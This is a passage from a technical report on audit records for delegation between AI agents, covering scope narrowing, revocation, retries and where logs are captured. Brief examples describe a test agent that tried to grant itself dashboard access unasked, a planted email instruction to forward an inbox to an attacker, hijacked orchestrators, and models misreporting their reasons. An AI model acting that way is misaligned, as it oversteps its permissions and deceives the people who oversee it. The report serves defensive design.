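If the payment system logs the token identifier T-2 with each payment, a reviewer can trace the 300 euros to delegation D-2 and from there find everything in the two tables.

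### What the published formats contain

Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose a set of audit records that different companies' systems could exchange. The September 2026 document is an individual Internet-Draft, a working paper that two engineers, from Ericsson and the research institute Fraunhofer SIT, have posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The IETF develops standards for the Internet but has not endorsed this draft, which expires in March 2027. It defines four types of record:

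- **Interaction Records** cover prompts, replies, approvals, refusals and conversations between agents. Dana's instruction to A at 10:00 would be one.
- **Action Records** cover what an agent did, at the point where the action took effect. B's payment would be one.
- **Delegation Records** cover the passing of authority from one party to another, with its scope and constraints. The delegation at 10:01 would be one.
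- **Authorization Transition Records** cover changes in permission over time, including new grants, added approvals, narrowing, withdrawal and expiry. Dana's withdrawal at 10:10 would be one.

The draft does not specify which record to use when an agent narrows authority while delegating it. Under the draft, an agent's system produces a Delegation Record when the agent "narrows or assigns authority", but the listed transitions also include "scope narrowing on exchange" (when an agent trades one token for another). A developer could reasonably write a Delegation Record, a record of the transition, or both. A developer who writes both would need to link them so that a reviewer does not count one reduction twice.

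The sample Delegation Record omits the delegator's scope. It shows agent-42 giving a sub-agent permission to send email until 10:30. The draft's other samples have the same trace identifier, but the only permission they show for agent-42 is to write to a calendar. From these records alone, a reviewer could not tell whether agent-42 passed on part of a wider grant or a permission it never had. The samples are only illustrations, and the mismatch is probably accidental, but a reviewer would have the same problem with a real log that used the same fields.

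The sample Authorization Transition Record comes closer to a narrowing record because it includes the previous permissions, the new ones, the event that triggered the change and the person responsible. However, it is the draft's only example of changed authority, and it shows a widening, in which a user's approval adds calendar write permission to the existing read permission. It also has no field for whose authority changed. The trace involves two agents, so a record of Dana's withdrawal with the same fields would show that she removed the right to pay, but not that she removed it from A.

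A second proposal, *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), puts the record inside the token. It extends OAuth, a widely used standard for giving software limited access to an account without the password. OAuth tokens can already list every agent in a chain, but they don't show the constraints that applied at each delegation. The proposal adds a list with one signed record per delegation, the most recent first. It is another individual Internet-Draft without IETF endorsement.

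Only four fields in each record are mandatory: the delegator, the recipient, the time and the signature of the authorisation server (the token service in Dana's example). The scope, a machine-readable policy and a summary of the operation are optional. If a record omits the scope, the reader has to take it from the token, which contains only the final scope. The draft also requires each hop's scope to be no wider than the one before, but this is hard to verify later if the records omit the scopes. The records have no field for the delegator's own scope, the expiry, the cause or the policy version. The token has its own expiry, so whoever keeps the records would need to save that too.

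An earlier version from March 2026, *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, gives an example in which a user taps a button to let a shopping assistant "manage cart". The assistant gives a second agent authority over both cart and inventory operations, and the second agent gives a third the right to check the stock of one item. The last delegation clearly narrows authority, but the first is doubtful because the user agreed to cart management and may not have had inventory in mind. The token includes a note that the assistant stretched the user's words to cover inventory. A reviewer who read only the last record would see nothing wrong, even if it showed the scope before and after. Each record therefore needs a link to its parent, and the record at the top of the chain needs a link to what the user approved.

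In the design by Shah and Kathrotia, the record also covers the data that moves between agents. The harness (all the code that runs between the model's calls) logs the task, the capabilities that the sub-agent receives, the origin and sensitivity of the information passed to it, and the result it returns. It also checks whether the sub-agent's capabilities are a subset of the delegator's and logs the outcome. The data fields are useful in a case like the confidential contract, where what the worker received matters as much as what it could do. But the delegation record has no fields for a request that the system narrowed, the cause of the narrowing, or the policy version.

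| Field | Kühlewind and Birkholz (sample Delegation Record) | Liu and colleagues (June) | Shah and Kathrotia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegator and recipient | Yes | Required | Yes |
| Link to the parent grant | To the preceding event | By position in the list | To the preceding record |
| Scope before | No | No | Perhaps, as the acting party's current authority |
| Scope requested | No | No | No |
| Scope granted | Yes | Optional | Yes |
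| Expiry | Yes | In the token only | No separate field |
| Task or purpose | No | Optional | Yes |
| Cause and policy version | No | No | No |
| Deciding component | No | Signature required | Checks and their results |
| What enforces each limit | No | No | No |
| Time | Yes | Required | Yes |

The "perhaps" is there because Shah and Kathrotia's general format, which applies to every kind of record, includes the authority of the component that acts. For a delegation this could be A's scope, but they do not say so. A team could start from any of the three and add the missing fields. The planned format for Kühlewind and Birkholz's transition records would need the fewest additions, since it already includes the state before and after.

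### Refusals and unchanged scopes

When *DelegateGuard* refuses the orchestrator's request for an outside address in the contract case, no token exists, the worker takes no action, and no data leaves. The refusal is therefore the only evidence that someone may have hijacked the orchestrator, and a log of only successful delegations would omit it.

A refusal record needs the requested scope and the reason for the refusal. Tran-Truong and colleagues' rules block a delegation if the child's grant would exceed the parent's, if the parent's grant is no longer active, or if the parent has no right to delegate further. An orchestrator that asks for an outside address deserves investigation, while one whose grant ended a second earlier probably just needs a new grant.

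A refused call isn't proof of an attack. Vuppala describes a test of an agent whose job was to file access requests. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and that the deadline was the next day, and within seconds the agent skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself, without being told to. He recommends logging the refused call where the agent cannot edit it, with a link to the original request, so that an investigator can see the caller, the resource and the reason. Without the link to the conversation about the deadline, the entry would look like an agent trying to seize administrator rights.

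Formats built around successful grants tend to omit refusals. Liu and colleagues store records only inside tokens, and a refused request produces no token. Kühlewind and Birkholz mention refusals among their Interaction Records, mainly as a person's answer to a request for approval. They don't include refusals among the changes in authority, which makes sense because a refusal leaves authority unchanged. In either design, the token service would have to write a separate entry for each request it refused.

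Partial grants lie in between. Dana's token service trimmed A's request from 1,000 euros to 500. A stricter service might have refused the request, and A could then have tried 900, 800 and so on down to 500. The final grant would be the same, so a log that recorded only that grant would hide A's repeated attempts to find the limit.

A delegation that reduces nothing also needs an entry, so that nobody mistakes a logging failure for an unchanged scope. The entry should say whether the system compared the scopes and found them equal, or did not compare them at all. Missing comparisons may be common, since the frameworks Dantuluri and Sundi examined do not narrow authority by default. The entry should also state which rules applied, because they can change between versions of a design. The March version of the OAuth proposal required the child's scope to be strictly smaller than the parent's,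 while the June version accepts an equal one, so a reviewer needs both the outcome and the rules to judge the delegation correctly.

Reviewers can also use these entries to look for agents with more authority than their tasks require by listing every delegation in the past month that passed on the full scope.

### A stated purpose is the agent's own claim

Several designs require a stated purpose. AIP requires every delegation to include a written reason, and the receiving system must reject a token if the reason is missing or empty. *Mandato* copies a declared purpose into every log entry, to help companies show that they used personal data only for the purpose they collected it for, as European data protection law requires. A stated purpose makes a log much easier to read and lets the reviewer compare the agent's actions with it.

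AIP's check that the text is not empty doesn't show that the text is true. A hijacked orchestrator could request authority to email an outside address and give as the reason that the client's lawyer needs a copy. That sentence would pass the check and look normal in the log. Even without an attacker, a model can misreport its reasons for acting, which is why Shah and Kathrotia have the harness write the records. But if the harness copies a sentence the model wrote, the record proves only that the model wrote it.

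The log should therefore record who stated the purpose. The field table in the Permit.io post does this with "declared intent", which means what the agent claimed it was trying to do. In Dana's example, the entry reads "as A stated it", and a separate field could hold Dana's own words from 10:00. If she had asked A only to prepare a list of overdue invoices, the difference between her instruction and A's "pay supplier 88's overdue invoices" would itself be an audit finding.

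*DelegateGuard* reduces the problem by using labels from a fixed hierarchy instead of free text. In the contract case, software can check that the worker's label, "contract.summarize/format", falls under the orchestrator's "contract.summarize". This confirms that the label is permitted but still not that the worker only formats, which the restrictions on operations and destinations must enforce.

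### Enforced limits and instructions in a prompt

B's instruction to pay only supplier 88 has its own row because no component enforced it. Developers write many such instructions, often in a file called CLAUDE.md for Claude Code or in similar files for other agents. *ActPlane* (2026) examined these files in 64 popular software projects and classed 64 per cent of their 2,116 statements as rules for the agent's behaviour and the rest as description. A developer could easily copy such rules into a log as the agent's scope.

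*When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) measured how many security rules in CLAUDE.md files have a matching control in the product. The study collected these files from 481 public projects and extracted 4,661 passages containing words such as "never" or "must". A language model classed 870 of the passages as security rules and looked for a built-in control that could apply each one. Two security practitioners independently checked 180 of the passages without seeing the model's answers.

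The share of rules with a matching control depends on how strictly a match is defined. Under the strictest standard, a control had to cover the same action, target, condition and approver as the rule, and 4.4 per cent of rules had one (95 per cent confidence interval 2.6 to 6.7). The share was 14.3 per cent under one practitioner's looser reading and 16.6 per cent by the language model's count. Yan treats the strict figure as the main estimate.

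Some rules have no matching built-in control for simple reasons. "Do not run rails credentials" has a match because Claude Code can block that exact command. "Never commit secrets or tokens" has none because the built-in controls check commands and file paths, not the contents of a commit. A rule to publish a package only when making a release also has no match, since the control can block the command or ask for approval every time but can't detect whether a release is under way.

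Shah and Kathrotia cite this study for the claim that 84 to 96 per cent of the security rules lacked a matching control in the harness. The range agrees with Yan's rounded figures of 4 to 16 per cent for rules with a match, but the wording is too broad. Yan counted only built-in controls that need no programming and excluded hooks, which are scripts that a team can attach to the agent's actions. Hooks are part of the harness as Shah and Kathrotia define it. Yan also says that a team may enforce an unmatched rule elsewhere. However, Yan did not check whether developers had switched on the matching controls, so some of the matched rules may also have been unprotected.

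In 50 files that one practitioner read in full, the extraction had found 66.3 per cent of the security rules, and nobody knows whether the missed rules have controls at the same rate. When Yan repeated the count on a second collection of files, the language model matched 25.1 per cent of the rules to built-in controls. No person checked those labels, and only about a third of the model's matches in the first collection held up under the strict standard, so the true rate in the second is probably well below 25 per cent. Most rules in both collections appear to lack a built-in control, but the exact share is uncertain and applies to one product in August 2026.

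The more useful finding for log design is that a rule's wording does not show whether anything enforces it. The model found matches for 23 per cent of rules whose first rule word was "never" and 19 per cent of those with "do not", with wide and overlapping margins of error. A reviewer who read "never pay other suppliers" in a log could not tell from the sentence whether the payment system would refuse such a payment. The enforcement field therefore has to record, for each limit, whether it is enforced and which component enforces it.

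Instructions still influence what an agent attempts. Yan cites earlier work in which removing a single sentence about scope from an agent's instructions raised the rate of out-of-scope actions from zero to 17.1 per cent. A reviewer who wants to know why B paid supplier 91 will want to see B's prompt, so instructions belong in the record under their own heading, as in B's entry. Shah and Kathrotia similarly suggest that when an agent loads an instruction file, the harness should log a fingerprint of the file and a list showing which rules are backed by a control.

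### The minimum and the useful additions

A field belongs in the minimum if a reviewer needs it to establish what the agent could do, who or what decided that, and what enforced it, and could not be sure of finding it anywhere else later. By that test, every narrowing record needs:

- identifiers for the record, the delegation and its parent
- the delegator, the recipient and the person or organisation they act for
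- the scope before and the scope granted, including limits, expiry and the right to delegate further
- the outcome (reduced, unchanged or refused), plus the requested scope and the reason if the system refused
- the cause and the deciding component
- what enforces each limit, or a statement that nothing does
- the time the change took effect

None of the three published formats meets this minimum without additions. The enforcement field is most likely to meet resistance, because the token service may not know what the payment system checks. In that case, an entry of "unknown" is acceptable and far better than letting readers assume that every limit in the record was enforced.

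The other fields are useful but optional. The requested scope on a successful delegation shows how much the agent tried to pass on, which helps in judging the agent but doesn't change what B was allowed to do. Software can compare the two scopes to find what the reduction removed, so storing that difference mainly saves the reviewer time. If the stored difference doesn't match the scopes, the scopes should prevail. The stated purpose and the instructions in the prompt help explain an agent's behaviour, but neither limits its authority, and they are the fields most likely to contain confidential text.

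Whether the minimum record should include the policy version depends on how the company stores its policies. The version helps a reviewer judge whether the token service should have granted 500 euros, but it isn't needed to establish what B could do at 10:12, because the granted scope already shows the result of applying the policy. A company that edits its policies in place should record the version and a copy of the text, since it can't recover the old policy later. A company that keeps every past version with exact dates can find the right one from the time of the decision.

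## Working out what an agent was allowed to do at a given moment

A scope is a set of permitted actions. Each action includes its details, so a payment of 300 euros to supplier 88 is one action and a payment of 301 euros is another. If S is the old scope and S′ is the new one, the change is a narrowing when

S′ ⊆ S

A change passes the test exactly when the old scope, S, already permitted every action that the new scope, S′, permits.

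Nobody can list every possible payment, so software compares the descriptions of the two scopes instead. B's grant passes on every line:

| Part of the scope | Test | A's grant and B's grant |
|---|---|---|
| List of actions | Every action on the new list is on the old one | "Read, pay" against "read, pay, start sub-agents" |
| Resource pattern | The old pattern matches everything the new one matches | "invoices/88/*" against "invoices/*" |
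| Amount | The new ceiling is no higher | 500 euros against 5,000 |
| Time | The new period starts no earlier and ends no later | 10:01 to 10:30 against 10:00 to 12:00 |

Testing each line separately works only if the limits apply to everything in the scope. Suppose A could pay supplier 88 up to 5,000 euros and supplier 91 up to 100 euros, and asked for a sub-agent that could pay supplier 91 up to 500 euros. Both checks would pass, because supplier 91 is on A's list and 500 is below A's highest limit, but A could not have paid supplier 91 that much itself. When a limit applies to a particular supplier or tool, the software has to compare whole rules.

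### Wildcards, exceptions, roles and swaps

A wildcard such as "read:*" covers whatever exists at the time. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft in which users sign a receipt for each grant, requires software to expand wildcards into concrete actions before comparing scopes. The result is correct when the check runs but can become wrong later. For example, if a database has two tables, invoices and contracts, and the parent may read and edit both by name while the child may read any table, the child passes the check. If someone adds a payroll table next week, the child can read it even though the parent can't. The log should therefore keep the expanded list with its date, or the system should compare the patterns themselves, which would have failed this child at the start.

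Exceptions cause a similar mistake. If a parent may read everything except payroll and its child may read everything, their lists of permitted actions are identical, but the child's scope is wider. Nelson's draft deals with this by requiring the child to keep all of the parent's prohibitions.

A role's permissions can change while its name stays the same. If the grants to A and B both use the role name "invoice clerk", the test passes because the names match. If an administrator later lets invoice clerks change suppliers' bank details, both grants become wider even though neither was edited. A reviewer then needs to know what the role included at the time, so the log should record changes to role definitions as well as changes to grants. Nelson's draft has an optional field for a fingerprint of the user's roles, groups and entitlements, which would show that something had changed but not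 what the role used to include.

Tools can change in the same way. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same. It also describes a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The policy matches that permission exactly, but the system issues a credential that covers sending mail in general. Every comparison between policies would pass, even though the mail service would deliver anything to anyone. The actions that the enforcement point allows must therefore also fit inside the approved scope.

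A swap removes one permission and adds another. If someone moved B's reading rights from supplier 88 to supplier 91, B would have as many permissions as before, but neither its old scope nor its new one would contain the other. The change would therefore fail the containment test and need the same approval as any other new permission. The log should list both the removed and the added permissions, because the label "narrowed" would hide the addition.

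### Letting a solver decide

Rules with several conditions are hard to compare by eye, but a program called a solver can often compare them exactly. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks each of an agent's tool calls against a policy. A language model writes the first policy from the user's task and proposes updates as the agent learns more. The solver Z3 then classifies each update as a narrowing, which takes effect automatically, or an expansion, which needs approval.

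Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. The new policy P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), so an unchanged policy counts as one. For each tool t, the solver checks that

for all arguments v: Φ(P′, t, v) ⇒ Φ(P, t, v)

Here Φ(P, t, v) is true if no "forbid" rule for the tool matches the arguments and at least one "allow" rule does. To prove that a change is a narrowing, a solver typically searches for a counterexample, a call that the new policy allows and the old one blocks. If the payment ceiling drops from 1,000 euros to 500, it looks for an amount that is at most 500 and above 1,000, and finds none. In the swap above, it would find a request to read supplier 91's invoices. That counterexample is worth logging because a reviewer can see from one line why the change was not a narrowing.

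In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The tasks turn out to require reading other messages and posting a summary to Slack, so an update adds three tools and needs approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the next update restricts posts to that recipient and takes effect automatically. One of the messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. If the model follows it and proposes adding the email tool, the solver classifies the update as an expansion.

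The paper's overview defines an expansion as a strictly larger set of calls, so it is unclear whether a swap, which removes some permitted calls and adds others, counts as one. Under the formal definition, which the algorithm follows, any update that permits even one new call is an expansion.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that malicious tool results could lead Progent to loosen its own limits. The warning seems to describe an earlier version of Progent. In the current version, an approver must approve any loosening, although the user can set the approver to accept everything. Shi and colleagues used that setting in their main tests to imitate a careless user, and the success rate of attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark still fell from 39.9 per cent to 1.0 per cent. The log therefore has to show whether a person read the request or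 the setting accepted it automatically, because an entry that says only "expansion approved" could mean either.

A solver can decide whether one scope contains another only if both are written in a suitably restricted formal language. Progent's rules can compare numbers, match text patterns, test whether a value is on a list and combine these conditions. No solver can check a rule such as "Pay only invoices that look legitimate." Solvers can also run out of time on complicated conditions, in which case the system should treat the change as an expansion and log the comparison as undecided.

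### Whether an equal scope is acceptable

Designers disagree about whether a parent agent may give a child all of its own permissions. The March version of the OAuth proposal by Liu and colleagues contradicts itself. It requires the server that issues tokens to enforce a strict subset, but its field definitions and its instructions to the receiving server allow a policy "equal to or more restrictive" than the parent's. The June version resolves the contradiction by allowing an equal policy.

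Mumega's blog post *Boundary Note 005* takes the opposite view, calling an equal scope a transfer and saying that such transfers lead to privilege escalation. The post relies on Nelson's draft, which requires a strictly smaller set of actions and rejects a child whose list covers the same actions in different words. But the checks the draft prescribes for verifying a sub-agent's receipt test only for containment. A verifier that ran only those checks would accept an equal scope that the issuer should have refused.

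The escalation argument is weak because a child with the same scope as its parent cannot do anything its parent could not. The ordinary containment test already forbids the post's example, in which a child writes to a database its parent could only read.

The stronger objections to equal scopes are that each copy of a broad credential gives an attacker another place to steal it, and that a parent that passes on everything has probably not checked what the task needs. A rule requiring strictly narrower scopes forces the parent to remove something, but the parent can comply by removing a permission that nobody would have used.

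The strict rule also blocks sensible delegations. An agent that may only read one invoice cannot hand that job to a replacement, because the only smaller set of actions is the empty one. Since Nelson's draft applies the rule to the list of actions, it would also reject a child allowed the same actions for ten minutes instead of a whole day, even though the shorter time limit reduces the child's permissions.

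Two designs make only some limits tighten at each link. Tran-Truong and colleagues require only the remaining delegation depth to fall, which guarantees that every chain ends. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) requires each link to narrow the scope but lets the expiry and conditions stay the same. None of the drafts has enough standing to settle the matter. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), itself an Internet-Draft, counts several dozen individual drafts on agent identity or delegation.

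Ordinary containment is the better test for accepting or refusing a delegation because it is enough to prevent escalation. A delegated scope equal to the delegator's should produce a warning for someone to investigate.

### Authority changes after the grant

The containment test compares two scopes at one moment, but a grant's scope can change many times before the grant ends. Zhou and Zhang point out that a valid credential does not prove that an action is still authorised, because another agent may have used up the allowance or someone may have withdrawn the grant. An auditor therefore needs to know the grant's state at time t, and six kinds of event can change that state.

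| Event | Effect on the grant | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Creates the scope | Dana authorises A at 10:00 |
| Narrowing | Replaces the scope with a smaller one | The company lowers B's ceiling to 200 euros |
| Approval | Adds an action, often for one use | Dana lets B make one payment of 800 euros |
| Withdrawal | Removes some or all of the scope | Dana ends A's right to pay at 10:10 |
| Expiry | Removes everything at a set time | B's grant ends at 10:30 |
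| Use | Reduces a remaining count or budget | B makes the one payment Dana approved |

A permission's expiry is easy to miss in a log because often no software acts when it happens, so no entry appears. The reviewer has to calculate the expiry time from the original grant.

To rebuild an agent's authority at time t:

1. Start from the action's delegation identifier and follow the parent links back to the person or organisation at the top.
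2. Collect every record that affects any grant in that chain, including withdrawals and uses.
3. Put the records in order.
4. For each grant, begin with its original scope and apply every change up to and including t. Remove the scope entirely if it has expired.
5. Intersect the results. The agent may do only what every grant in the chain permits at t.

With Sᵢ(t) as the scope of grant i at time t, the authority in force at the end of a chain of n grants is

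F(t) = S₁(t) ∩ S₂(t) ∩ … ∩ Sₙ(t)

For simple scopes, this means keeping the actions and resources common to all the grants, the lowest ceiling, the earliest end and every condition.

If every delegation had been a proper narrowing and nothing had changed since, the last grant alone would give the same answer as the intersection of all the grants in the chain. The intersection protects the reviewer when either condition fails. Nelson's verifier compares a sub-agent's receipt with its immediate parent but does not check the parent against the grandparent, so an over-wide grant in the middle of a chain could escape notice if its holder only delegated from it and never used it. Hassan's draft has the verifier check every link. The intersection also includes every link, so an over-wide grant cannot enlarge the result.

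Some agents have more than one parent. In *VERA*, Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026) treat each route from the top to an agent as a separate path. A path is valid at time t if nobody has withdrawn any of its links by then, and the agent keeps its authority as long as at least one path is valid. They tested this on 500 recorded runs of LangGraph workflows. A rule that cuts off everything below a withdrawn link would have wrongly stopped a shared agent in all 320 cases where another parent still authorised it.

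Withdrawals also have to be applied together. If Dana and her manager have each given B the right to pay, B keeps that right until both grants are withdrawn. A program that calculated the effect of each withdrawal separately and added up the results would wrongly show that B could still pay after both. When there are several paths, the reviewer should calculate F(t) for each and check whether any one of them covers the whole action. Combining the supplier from one path with the ceiling from another would create a permission that nobody granted.

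### B's authority at 10:05 and 10:12

By 10:05 the only records for B's chain are the two grants. By 10:12 there is also Dana's withdrawal.

| Time | A's grant | B's grant | B's authority in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 | Read all invoices, pay up to 5,000 euros, until 12:00 | Read supplier 88's invoices, pay up to 500 euros, until 10:30 | Read supplier 88's invoices, pay up to 500 euros |
| 10:12 | Read all invoices, until 12:00 | Read supplier 88's invoices, pay up to 500 euros, until 10:30 | Read supplier 88's invoices |

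At 10:05 the lower of the two ceilings is 500 euros, so B could have paid 300 euros. At 10:12 payment is no longer in A's grant, so it is not in the intersection. B may still read the invoices.

This calculation assumes that withdrawing a grant also withdraws the grants below it in the chain. In Nelson's draft, whoever withdraws a grant chooses whether to include those below it, and if they don't, the lower grants remain valid until someone withdraws them too. In that case, B could still pay 500 euros at 10:12. The log must therefore record how far down the chain each withdrawal reaches.

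The payment system may also accept payments that the calculation rules out. If B's token is self-contained, it carries a ceiling, expiry and signature that the payment system can check without contacting any other system. If the payment system doesn't check whether permission has been withdrawn, it will accept B's 300 euros at 10:12 and keep accepting B's payments until 10:30, twenty minutes after Dana tried to stop them.

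The log therefore needs the time of the withdrawal and the time at which each enforcement point applied it:

| Payment system applied the withdrawal | Expected response to B's payment at 10:12 |
|---|---|
| At 10:11 | Refuse it, so an accepted payment points to a fault |
| At 10:14 | Accept it, because the withdrawal had not yet taken effect there |
| Never | Accept it, and any others within the ceiling until 10:30 |

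The delay depends on how often a system is set to check the list of withdrawals. Nelson recommends every 60 seconds for live work and every 300 seconds for batch work. With 60-second checks, the payment system would detect the withdrawal by about 10:11 and refuse B's payment. With 300-second checks, it might not detect the withdrawal until 10:15.

Zhu and Wang (2026) address this gap in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*. In their design, a central ledger first ends the old authority, which stops anyone issuing new grants under it. Each service then sets up its own barrier and certifies what it accepted before the barrier. In a small simulated test, three runs without a barrier accepted a previously scheduled action, including one that had ended the authority in the ledger. All four runs with a barrier rejected the action.

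"B paid at 10:12" is also ambiguous. B may have sent the request at 10:09, the payment system may have accepted it at 10:11, and the money may have moved at 10:12. Withdrawing B's authority does not cancel a request that the payment system has already accepted, so the log should record these three times separately.

### Clock differences and late records

Dana's withdrawal and B's payment are recorded two minutes apart, but by different clocks. If the payment system's clock runs three minutes fast, its 10:12 is 10:09 on the token service's clock, and B paid before the withdrawal. If the clocks might differ by up to ε, timestamps can establish the order of two events only when they are more than ε apart. The clocks of well-maintained servers usually agree to within a fraction of a second, which is close enough to order these two events. The clock on a laptop running an agent may not, so Nelson's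 draft relies on the log's timestamps instead of the client's clock.

Sequence numbers avoid much of the problem with clocks. If the payment system numbers its own entries and applies the withdrawal of permission as entry 4,411, a payment at entry 4,415 came afterwards, even if its timestamp is earlier. Zhu and Wang order events this way within each service and do not compare numbers across services.

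Records can also arrive late. Suppose a reviewer rebuilds B's authority at 10:20, but the record of Dana's withdrawal does not reach the log until 10:25. The reviewer will find that B could pay at 10:12, while the same calculation an hour later will show that it could not. Liu, Yu and Jiang state the same limit for their method, which is exact only for withdrawals the verifier has seen. Each record should give the time the change took effect and the time the record reached the log, and each reconstruction should name the last log entry it used.

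If a record is missing or two records conflict, the result may have to be "indeterminate". Zhu and Wang use that term when evidence is incomplete, and they don't allow a timeout to change the result to a pass. For example, a payment system that has not confirmed a withdrawal of permission may have applied it or may never have received it.

### One approval used several times

An approval for one payment should end after that payment, but an agent that retries may pay again. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose user has confirmed one transfer of 500 dollars. The token service issues a single-use token and the transfer succeeds, but the acknowledgement is lost. The agent then requests a new single-use token and transfers another 500 dollars. Each token was used only once, as intended, but the agent made two transfers on one approval.

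To see how often agents would repeat a request, the team ran models from three families on 282 high-risk actions. Each action ended in one of four uncertain ways, with three repetitions, for 10,152 runs. The agents made an equivalent second request in 39.8 per cent of runs. The rate was 58 per cent after a lost acknowledgement, 46 per cent after a timeout, 31 per cent after an ambiguous result and 24 per cent after a delegation or restart. Since every run included an uncertain outcome, these figures measure how agents act when something goes wrong, not how often double payments occur in normal use.

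The remedy is to count uses of the approval instead of uses of the token. Xu and colleagues keep a lasting record that ties together the action, the user's confirmation and the permitted number of uses, b. Each use moves from issued to prepared to committed, and a repeated request leads back to the same record. If the records and the database are sound, then

completed actions ≤ admitted actions ≤ issued uses ≤ b

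The first inequality also depends on the payment system, which must recognise the identifier shared by all retries and return the earlier result without paying again. An ordinary server-side ledger with the same records worked as well as the team's own token format, so a company can get the protection without adopting the format.

Recognising that two requests are equivalent is harder. In a separate test on differently worded requests for the same action, 13.9 per cent were initially mistaken for new requests, and rules written for each tool cut this to 0.9 per cent. Zhou and Zhang note that an agent may also split a request or switch tools after a timeout. For example, two transfers of 250 dollars would not look like a retry of one transfer of 500 dollars.

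Systems also count failed attempts differently. In *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, an attempt uses up the permit even if the tool fails. In the design by Xu and colleagues, the agent can resume the same use after a failure. A second attempt after a failure would therefore break Agenra's rule but not Xu and colleagues' rule. To show whether an attempt was allowed, the log should link it to its approval and record whether it succeeded, failed or had an unknown outcome. B's own grant set no limit on the number of payments, so if B had paid the same 300 euros twice before the withdrawal, both payments would have been allowed.

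Suppose B sent the payment at 10:09, heard nothing, and tried again at 10:12, but permission for the payment was withdrawn between the two attempts. The test rules in *Permission to Retry* (2026) require current authority for the second attempt, so B's retry would fail. Xu and colleagues let a retry continue if the system had prepared the payment before the withdrawal. *Permission to Retry* accepts that a system may choose that rule and says reviewers should then judge the system by it. Even if the payment system refuses the retry, the first attempt may have gone through, and only the payment system can confirm whether the 300 euros left the account.

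## Where to capture the record and how to protect it

At least five components could have recorded B's delegation at 10:01: agent A, the harness that runs A, a gateway between the agents and their tools, the token service, and the payment system that B used eleven minutes later. Each has different information, and a fault or attack in each would corrupt a different part of the record.

| Component | What it can record | What it misses | What it could falsify |
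|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Its request and its stated reason | The policy behind the decision | Everything it writes |
| Harness | Prompts, tool lists, the start of each sub-agent | Limits that other systems enforce, and calls by other routes | Everything it writes, if someone takes over the machine |
| Gateway | Every call that passes through it, and the outcome | Calls that go around it | Which delegation a call belonged to |
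| Token service | The scope before, requested and granted, the policy, and refusals | What the agents did afterwards | The scope it granted, although a saved copy of the signed token would expose this |
| Receiving service | The token, the action and the result | The wider grant, refused requests and unused tokens | Whether an action took place |

### Why the agent's own account is not enough

A requested 1,000 euros for B, and the token service granted 500. If A writes the record from its own request, it will enter 1,000, which is wrong even if nobody has attacked A. An attacker who has hijacked A can make it enter any figure, and a signature would prove only that A wrote the entry.

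Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore treat the agent as untrusted and keep the store of audit records logically separate from it. An agent's record of itself is useful telemetry, but an outsider has no reason to accept it as proof. Their draft also allows a simpler arrangement, in which each agent runs its own store and sends copies to the other agent's store over their existing connection. If two companies run the agents, each has a copy the other cannot edit, but a company that runs both agents controls both copies.

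The agent's account is still worth keeping, because no other component has the reason A gave for its request. A reviewer can also compare the account with the token service's record and look further if the two don't match.

The harness's log is more reliable because the model does not write its entries. However, the harness often runs on the same machine as the agent, and an agent that can run shell commands may be able to change files there. Mishra and Sharad make a similar distinction between ways of building a gateway. A wrapper inside the agent's software is easy to install but gives only best-effort coverage. A separate proxy, combined with network rules that block every other route, is much harder to bypass.

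Their gateway also separates what it observed from what the agent supplied. It records the authenticated user, the time, the tool's address and the delegation identifier itself, and treats the agent's task labels as untrusted hints. If the two sources conflict, the gateway's value is used and the conflict can be logged as a warning. In a small test with real tool calls, the extra fields increased each event from 341 to 588 bytes and added 0.01 milliseconds to a typical call (0.29 milliseconds at the 95th percentile). A complete narrowing record would be larger because it also includes the scopes.

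Some designs concentrate on the tool call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* makes it the basic unit of analysis because identity, permission and evidence all have to come together there. The tool call is the right place to decide whether B may pay, but logging only there starts too late. If B never makes a call, a log of tool calls will not show that B had the right to spend 500 euros, or that A tried to give it 1,000.

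The token service should write the narrowing record because only it has the original, requested and granted scopes. The payment system should log the token's identifier with each payment. A gateway can log the identifier for calls to outside services that the company cannot modify, and the harness can add the prompt.

The broker that Dantuluri and Sundi tested combines two of these roles. It issues tokens, and it also checks every tool call and adds the delegation chain to a log. On a laptop, issuing a token took about 5.4 microseconds and checking a call about 2.6, excluding any network delay. This design puts nearly everything a reviewer needs in one component, but anyone who takes over that component can falsify the records of both the grant and the action. Their tests also found that an attacker who could present the victim's machine identity could use a stolen token. The log would presumably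 attribute the attacker's calls to the victim, and any log of this kind has the same limit.

### Token Exchange: the issuer takes part in every reduction

OAuth Token Exchange lets software trade one token for another. The protocol comes from IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, also known as RFC 8693, which Jones and colleagues (2020) wrote. Unlike the individual drafts on agents, it is a published standard. B's delegation could work like this:

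1. A sends the token service the token it holds from Dana, a token that identifies B, the service where B will work, and the scope it wants for B.
2. The token service authenticates A, validates both tokens and applies its policy.
3. It returns a new token for B or an error. In the standard's own example, the new token lasts one minute.
4. B presents the new token to the payment system, which checks its scope and expiry.

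By step 3, the token service has all the information needed for the narrowing record and can write it before B receives the token. The standard does not require the service to write this record or to issue a narrower token. It describes narrowing only as a possibility.

A request can also cover more than its author intended. Jones and colleagues define a request as covering every permission it names at every service it names. If A names two permissions, "read" and "pay", and two services, the invoice database and the payment system, the request covers four combinations, though A may have needed only to read at the first and pay at the second. Two separate requests would have been narrower. The record should list the combinations the service granted.

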